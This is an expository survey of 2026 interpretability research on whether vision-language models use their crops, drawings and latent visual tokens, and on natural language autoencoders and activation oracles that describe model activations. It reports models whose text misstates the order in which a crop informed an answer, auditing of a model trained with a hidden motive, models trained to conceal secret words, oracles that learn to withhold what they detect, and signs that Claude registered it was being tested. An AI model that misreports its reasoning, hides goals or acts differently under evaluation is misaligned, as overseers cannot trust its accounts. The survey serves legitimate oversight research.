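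If we add "The fork is right of the plate" and draw the fork at (15.5, 5), it is 5.5 units from the plate. Any drawing that fits both sentences shows the cup to the left of the fork, so a model that looks at the drawing gets this correct conclusion without further reasoning. But the drawing also puts either the cup or the fork closer to the plate, depending on which of the two positions the cup has. A model that used these distances to answer which is closer would be relying on an arbitrary choice in its own drawing. Describing either drawing in words as "left of" is accurate, but omits the distances that such an answer would depend on.

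One way to detect this is to keep the text fixed and have the model draw the picture again. *Sketch, Don't Paint* (2026) does this with models that generate images from random noise by changing the starting noise. It also replaces the picture with noise, a grey canvas or a copy of the original input, or leaves it out. The copy is a useful control because seeing the input twice could help even if the model's own drawing adds nothing.

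### Whether models look at their crops

Some models zoom in on part of an image before they answer. Their text then reads as if the answer came from the enlarged detail. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested whether it did in six openly available models by replacing each crop a model requested with one of the same shape from a random place in the image. The table shows accuracy on V*, a test that requires finding small details.

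| Model | No crops | Requested crops | Random crops | Random-crop runs that reached the limit on calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |

For DeepEyes and Thyme, the content of the crops made almost no difference. Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B often detected that the crop did not match their request, and repeated the request until they ran out of calls, so some of their errors are missing answers. When Wang and colleagues forced the models to answer at the call limit, accuracy rose but stayed well below normal.

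To measure the effect of a single crop, they stopped the model before and after it and compared the probabilities of the answer options:

gap = probability of the correct option − probability of the strongest wrong option

visual evidence gain = gap after the requested crop − gap after a random crop

For DeepEyes, a requested crop widened the gap by 0.412 on average and a random crop by 0.359, so most of the improvement came from making the request, regardless of what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the improvement came from what the crop showed.

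Wang and colleagues classified a run as "calling without looking" if the model was already nearly certain of the right answer before its first crop, or if no crop had a measurable benefit. These criteria covered 72.8 percent of DeepEyes's runs and 70.7 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's. The label fits DeepEyes but seems too strong for Qwen3-VL-8B, which was often nearly certain beforehand but still reacted strongly to wrong crops. People also check things they are almost sure of, and such a check can be real even if it changes nothing.

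Still, an account of such a run can easily mislead. In about 58 percent of the runs with this label, the model's text already gave the final answer before the model received the cropped image. An explanation such as "I zoomed in and saw that the sign is red" would get the order of events wrong in those runs.

### Whether drawings drive the answer

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,200 problems that are hard to solve from a verbal description of the image. The models reasoned in text alone, planned drawings without seeing them, or asked a separate program for drawings and received them. In a fourth condition, the program returned plausible but wrong drawings.

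| Model | Text only | Planned drawings | Requested drawings | Wrong drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

Drawings rarely improved overall scores, but wrong drawings lowered them, so a model can depend on a picture without benefiting from it. On questions about how several objects in a 3D scene relate, o3 scored 55 percent with text only, 59 percent with the requested drawings and 35 percent with wrong ones. On geometry, GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent with text only, 60 percent when it only planned drawings and 46 percent when it saw them. More than half of the drop therefore occurred without any picture.

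Wrong drawings changed 32.7 to 54.2 percent of answers, depending on the model. Some answers would presumably also change between two runs with correct drawings, so the share decided by the pictures may be smaller. The requested drawings were also often inaccurate, which meant that the model received a different picture from the one described in the text. A judge model rated nearly all the requests as relevant, with averages of 0.96 to 0.99 out of 1, but gave the drawings only 0.59 to 0.63 for following the requests correctly.

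Results are also mixed for models that generate their own images. *How and What to Imagine?* (2026) let a model generate an image and then blocked attention from the answer to that image. After standard training, the answer depended little on the image. It did depend on the image after training that hid parts of the original views, so that the model had to get the missing information from its own image. Whether a model uses this kind of image can therefore depend on its training, and inspecting the image would not show whether the model used it.

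*VBVR-Pro* (2026) found that disrupting intermediate images did much more harm than disrupting the text between them. Its models produce an image or video as their final output, which probably makes earlier images more important. Some of its image and text interventions also differ greatly in size. For example, covering an image with strong noise destroys far more information than changing "left" to "right" in a sentence.

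*Visual Scaffolding* (2026) uses a more careful design. It replays a model's own run up to one visual state, replaces only that state and lets the model continue. Replays without a replacement reproduced the original runs exactly. Replacing the state still had an effect when the researchers tried other substitutes, each with the same vector length as the original state, so the effect was probably due to what the state contained.

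*Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) measured how well a model could predict a given piece of written reasoning with and without the images that belonged in it. Including the images made the text harder to predict, raising the loss by 0.38 with three images and by 5.99 with nine. With many images, a model did as well or better using the text alone.

The text around the pictures can also be misleading because of how models learn to write it. For *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026), a second model with access to the correct answer wrote the training examples around existing images. Its instructions were to write as if it were generating the images during the reasoning, and not to reveal the answer early. A model trained on these examples may write "I will draw a bird's-eye view to check the distance" because such sentences come before images in its training data. Separate tests are needed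 to determine whether it then uses the view to check anything.

### Vectors in place of pictures

Some models combine the two approaches and reason with latent visual tokens, which are vectors that stand in for an intermediate image. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) replaced these vectors with random noise or with values close to zero, and the answers barely changed. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four designs and also found that replacing the vectors had little or no effect.

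These results resemble Coconut's on graph questions, and the explanation may be similar. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) points out that latent visual tokens come with markers and a fixed format as well as content, and tests these separately. A model could benefit from the extra positions or the accompanying training even if the vectors contain no usable picture.

*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports a partial exception, a model called ReaLVR that was trained to base its latent tokens more closely on the image. Replacing the eight tokens that received the most attention from the answer lowered the probability of the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.59, a larger drop than in the comparison models. The answer therefore depends partly on these tokens, although most of its probability remained after they were replaced.

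## Descriptions of activations in ordinary language

Vocabulary projection turns an activation into a ranked list of words. An activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, produces sentences instead. Sentences can express what a list of words can't, such as "the model plans to end the line with *rabbit*". But language models can write plausible sentences that have little basis, so a verbalizer's output needs at least as much checking as any other explanation.

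### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. In the usual design, described in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026), the oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. Researchers replace the placeholders' vectors with activations from one layer of the studied model, and the oracle writes an answer.

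To train an oracle, researchers need questions about activations that they can already answer. For example, they can give the model a set of instructions, record its activations and ask the oracle what the instructions were. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, see the need for known answers as the main weakness of the approach, because the oracle then has to generalise to the facts that researchers want to find out.

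Wrong answers are also hard to diagnose. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text stating that Carl Reiner hosted an awards ceremony on March 9, 2002. An oracle might report only that there was a ceremony, or name the wrong host. Because the oracle reads the activation and answers in a single step, nobody can tell whether the activation lacked the name or the oracle failed to read it. The oracle may also have produced a likely name from its own knowledge.

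### Rebuilding the activation from a description

A natural language autoencoder does not need known answers. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train together:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only the description and produces a vector.
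3. The error is the squared distance between this vector and h.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer write descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

Plain copies of the model produced nonsense at first, so the researchers began by training both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's output close to this starting point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the error itself does not require the description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

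They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (average error of the rebuilt vectors / average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt vectors have an error of 3, the fraction of error removed is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8. Training on the summaries alone typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, so a summary of the preceding text accounts for roughly half of the final figure.

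The fraction can be high even when a description omits something important. Suppose an activation differs from the mean by 3 along a direction for the topic and by 1 along a direction for the planned answer. Guessing the mean then gives a squared error of 3² + 1² = 10. A description that conveys the topic perfectly but omits the planned answer leaves a squared error of 1, so the fraction for this activation is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

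### Identifying a state without describing it correctly

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The method counts a description as good if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.
2. To rebuild the activation, the reconstructor only needs a description that identifies which activation it is.
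3. A description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does in the model.
4. A good reconstruction therefore does not establish that the description is true.

In their example, an activation is described as occurring on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half of the description may be enough to reconstruct the vector. If someone replaced the second half with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction error would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector. An intervention could distinguish the two claims, because they predict different behaviour.

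If the verbalizer and the reconstructor both swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse", every reconstruction error would stay the same, but every description containing either word would be wrong. A flexible alignment map allows the same kind of error, though here two language models do the translating. Minimizing the reconstruction error does not prevent such a swap, although the initial summaries and the penalty on style make it unlikely.

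*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner that comes close to this case. They started one autoencoder on ordinary descriptions and another on implausible ones. The fraction explained ended at 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second. A judge model rated 7.6 percent of the first autoencoder's claims as plausible, compared with 0.7 percent of the second's. Even for the first autoencoder, the share of plausible claims had fallen from 21 percent during reinforcement learning.

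Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that truth affects the error. They removed single claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much the error grew, according to Šekrst and Geld. Removing true claims increased the error more than removing false ones, though the trend was noisy. But removing false claims related to the text also increased it more than removing unrelated false ones, which suggests the reconstructor responds to closeness in meaning. The rate of invented claims also stayed flat during training, whereas one would expect it to fall if the error penalised falsehood effectively.

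The argument is sound, but it shows only that we need other evidence to find out how often the descriptions are true, not that they are usually false.

### Evidence from steering and audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran one such test on Claude Opus 4.6, using the couplet in which Lindsey and colleagues had found features for "rabbit" before their model began the second line. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model along the difference between the two vectors, at the line break only. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked about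 half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the reconstructor translates words into directions the model uses. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because a strong push towards "mouse" might put a mouse in the output even if the model had planned nothing. Šekrst and Geld add that this test measures the model's behaviour rather than the reconstruction error. They suggest routinely editing a claim about what a state does and checking whether the rebuilt vector moves. If it doesn't, the reconstruction does not support the claim. If it does, one can steer the model with the difference between the rebuilt vectors and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

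Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions reflect arithmetic on activations. They combined the activations for three words, as in the classic example where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen", and had the verbalizers of four open models describe the result. Between 80 and 87 percent of the descriptions named the expected fourth word, and hardly any mentioned the subtracted word. The combined vectors did not come from any text, so this is good evidence that a verbalizer responds to the content of a vector.

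The method has also led researchers to facts they could check elsewhere. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote any of it, and suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker. The researchers followed this lead and found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. These faulty examples are a likely cause of the behaviour, but they do not confirm that the model had formed a belief about the user.

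Anthropic's announcement of its own method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports an auditing test. Researchers had trained the target model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, to have one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Without access to the training data, an auditor found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3 percent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

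Anthropic also used the descriptions to look for suspicions that Claude did not state. For 26 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark, the descriptions showed signs that Claude thought it was being tested, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only registers that a prompt looks artificial would produce the same contrast. Something in the model differs between tests and real use, but the comparison doesn't show that the model believes it is being tested.

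The developers themselves are cautious about single claims. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that invented details usually fit the subject, as when a text mentions a dynasty and the description names a particular king. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic advises reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming findings by other methods.

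Šekrst and Geld reply that there is often no other method for studying hidden aims and beliefs in a released model. This goes a little too far, since their own steering test would apply there too. That test would show how the state affects behaviour, but it might not settle whether "belief" is the right word for it.

### Rivals that differ in one claim

The advice to read for themes assumes that descriptions capture the general subject better than the details. Denamganaï measured this difference using a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 conversations. The test compares the verbalizer's description of an activation with rival descriptions. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector, and the score is that vector's cosine similarity to the real activation. The test favours the method, because the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer and the score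 uses the real activation, which a human reader would not have.

| Rival description | How often the verbalizer's own description scored higher |
|---|---|
| A description of a different conversation's activation | 320 of 320 comparisons |
| The same description with one claim made false | 60.2% |
| The same description with one word replaced mechanically | 48.0% to 50.9% |

The middle figure comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Its 95 percent interval runs from 47.1 to 72.8 percent, which includes the 50 percent that guessing would give. In this test, the descriptions therefore identify their activations perfectly but barely help to separate true claims from false ones.

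In one conversation, the false version of the description changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Edits like this, which made a claim false, increased the angle between the rebuilt vector and the real activation by 0.06 degrees on average. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. A private code between the two parts does not seem to explain this, because when another model rewrote whole descriptions in its own words, the typical damage was only 2.1 percent of the distance to a different conversation's description.

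The result comes from a single checkpoint, and all the false claims were about the conversation, so anyone could have checked them by reading it. Denamganaï did not test claims about what a model plans or intends, which are the main reason to use a verbalizer.

Denamganaï also had to assume that the verbalizer's original description was true. If the verbalizer had invented the detail that was then altered, both versions were false and even a perfect judge could only guess. This would explain the whole shortfall only if about 80 percent of the altered details were invented. That share is high, but it is hard to rule out because Zhang and Turner, also using Qwen2.5-7B, reported low figures for plausible claims. Either way, a reader could not rely on the details.

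### Whether verbalizers reveal more than the text does

A verbalizer that only summarises the input is of little use to someone who can read the input. It should provide privileged information, meaning information about the model that the text alone does not give. Denamganaï describes work by Millicent Li and colleagues, who found that a reader with only the transcript could solve existing tests of verbalizers. They also found that the descriptions often reflected the verbalizer's knowledge rather than that of the model under study. Denamganaï also cites a study in which Audrey Anurin concluded that released natural language autoencoders act largely as summarisers. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by another model's verbalizer, though with some loss.

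Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed harder tests. In one, Qwen3-8B judged a blog author's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. It received either the text itself or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The verbalizer wrote the descriptions from activations alone, so Qwen3-8B must have represented clues that it did not use when given the text.

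But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B when given only the text. The descriptions revealed what Qwen3-8B had represented, not facts missing from the text. A verbalizer has much less to add on this test for a model as capable as Opus 4.8.

Secrets in a model's weights are a clearer case because the text need not contain them. Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the retrained version and had a verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of these models. The most informative activations came from tokens before the user's message, so the verbalizer could not have guessed the word from a conversation.

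Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether a description shows what caused an answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square marking the right option, followed by one with the square on a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge read the description of its activation at that square and decided whether the hint had caused the error. The researchers determined the true cause by asking the question again without the hint. After early gains, neither longer training nor a better design improved the results.

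They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite earlier work by Karvonen and colleagues, which found that several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, predicted the effects of prompt changes no better than the transcript alone. This is a serious problem for using the descriptions as explanations, because an explanation of an answer should help predict when the answer would change.

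### Inventions and blind spots

Longer training does not reliably make the descriptions more useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every score rose during the first 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible technique for a maths problem or to reveal a book's period, although the reconstructions kept improving. Results on secret words also kept improving for most of the training. The declines may have occurred because some information useful to an auditor contributes little to rebuilding the vector, as with the planned answer in the example above.

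Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a judge to a short final phase of training. The judge rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised those it contradicted. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge could check only claims about the text, so it did not correct claims about the model's reasoning.

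Zhao and colleagues use one model to reconstruct the source text from an activation without seeing any question, and another to answer questions from the reconstruction alone. Training rewards the first model for preserving the gist, the details, and names and numbers. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, this method scored 0.59 for gist and 0.62 for details, compared with 0.45 and 0.53 for the best earlier method. It also invented patients' names far less often. However, the reward training increased the share of highly repetitive reconstructions from under 1 percent to 28 percent. And because the target is the source text, even a perfect reconstruction would give a reader no information beyond that text.

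Verbalizers can also omit something they have detected. Bersia and Gaintseva trained versions of Qwen3-8B to give clues about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it, then asked activation oracles to name the word.

| The oracle had trained on activations from | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A version hiding a different word | 71% |
| A version hiding the same word | 35% |

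The last oracle did worst, although one would expect it to be the specialist. A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but learned not to report it. The differences between oracles were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that oracles learn their own patterns of reporting, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is poor evidence that the concept is absent. Their results and those of Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer trained on the original model can be the better choice for explaining a retrained one.

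A verbalizer can also miss information in a layer it doesn't read. The standard autoencoder reads only one layer. For six secret words, Bazzani and Mossing got better results when they gave it activations from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on. A version that reads 28 layers at once recovered these words more often.

### Which states a model can put into words

Perhaps only some of a model's internal states are available to language in the first place. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues look for the concepts that a model is ready to mention if the occasion arises. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation h at one layer affects the final layer's vectors at the same position and later ones. Averaging these effects over many positions and 1,000 texts gives a matrix J for each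 layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores for all words in the vocabulary are

scores = unembedding matrix × J × h

Vocabulary projection is the Jacobian lens calculation without J. Suppose the later layers usually turn the direction (1, 0) into (0, 1), and (0, 1) is the unembedding vector for "rabbit". For the activation (1, 0), vocabulary projection gives "rabbit" a score of 0 and the Jacobian lens gives it a score of 1. The averaging matters because it favours states that tend to bring up a word in many contexts over those that do so in only one.

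When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" along the way, although neither word was in the prompt or the output. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a few such word directions are strongly active at a time, and that most of the model's features lie outside the space these directions define. When they suppressed this space, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input but struggled with more complex reasoning. The part of its processing that the model can put into words therefore seems small but important for reasoning.

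The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, so the true share may be larger. "Verbalizable" here means that the model itself is disposed to say the word. People or other programs may be able to describe the remaining states, as researchers did for the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. A natural language autoencoder could in principle learn to describe them too, but its training rewards this only if the description helps rebuild the vector.
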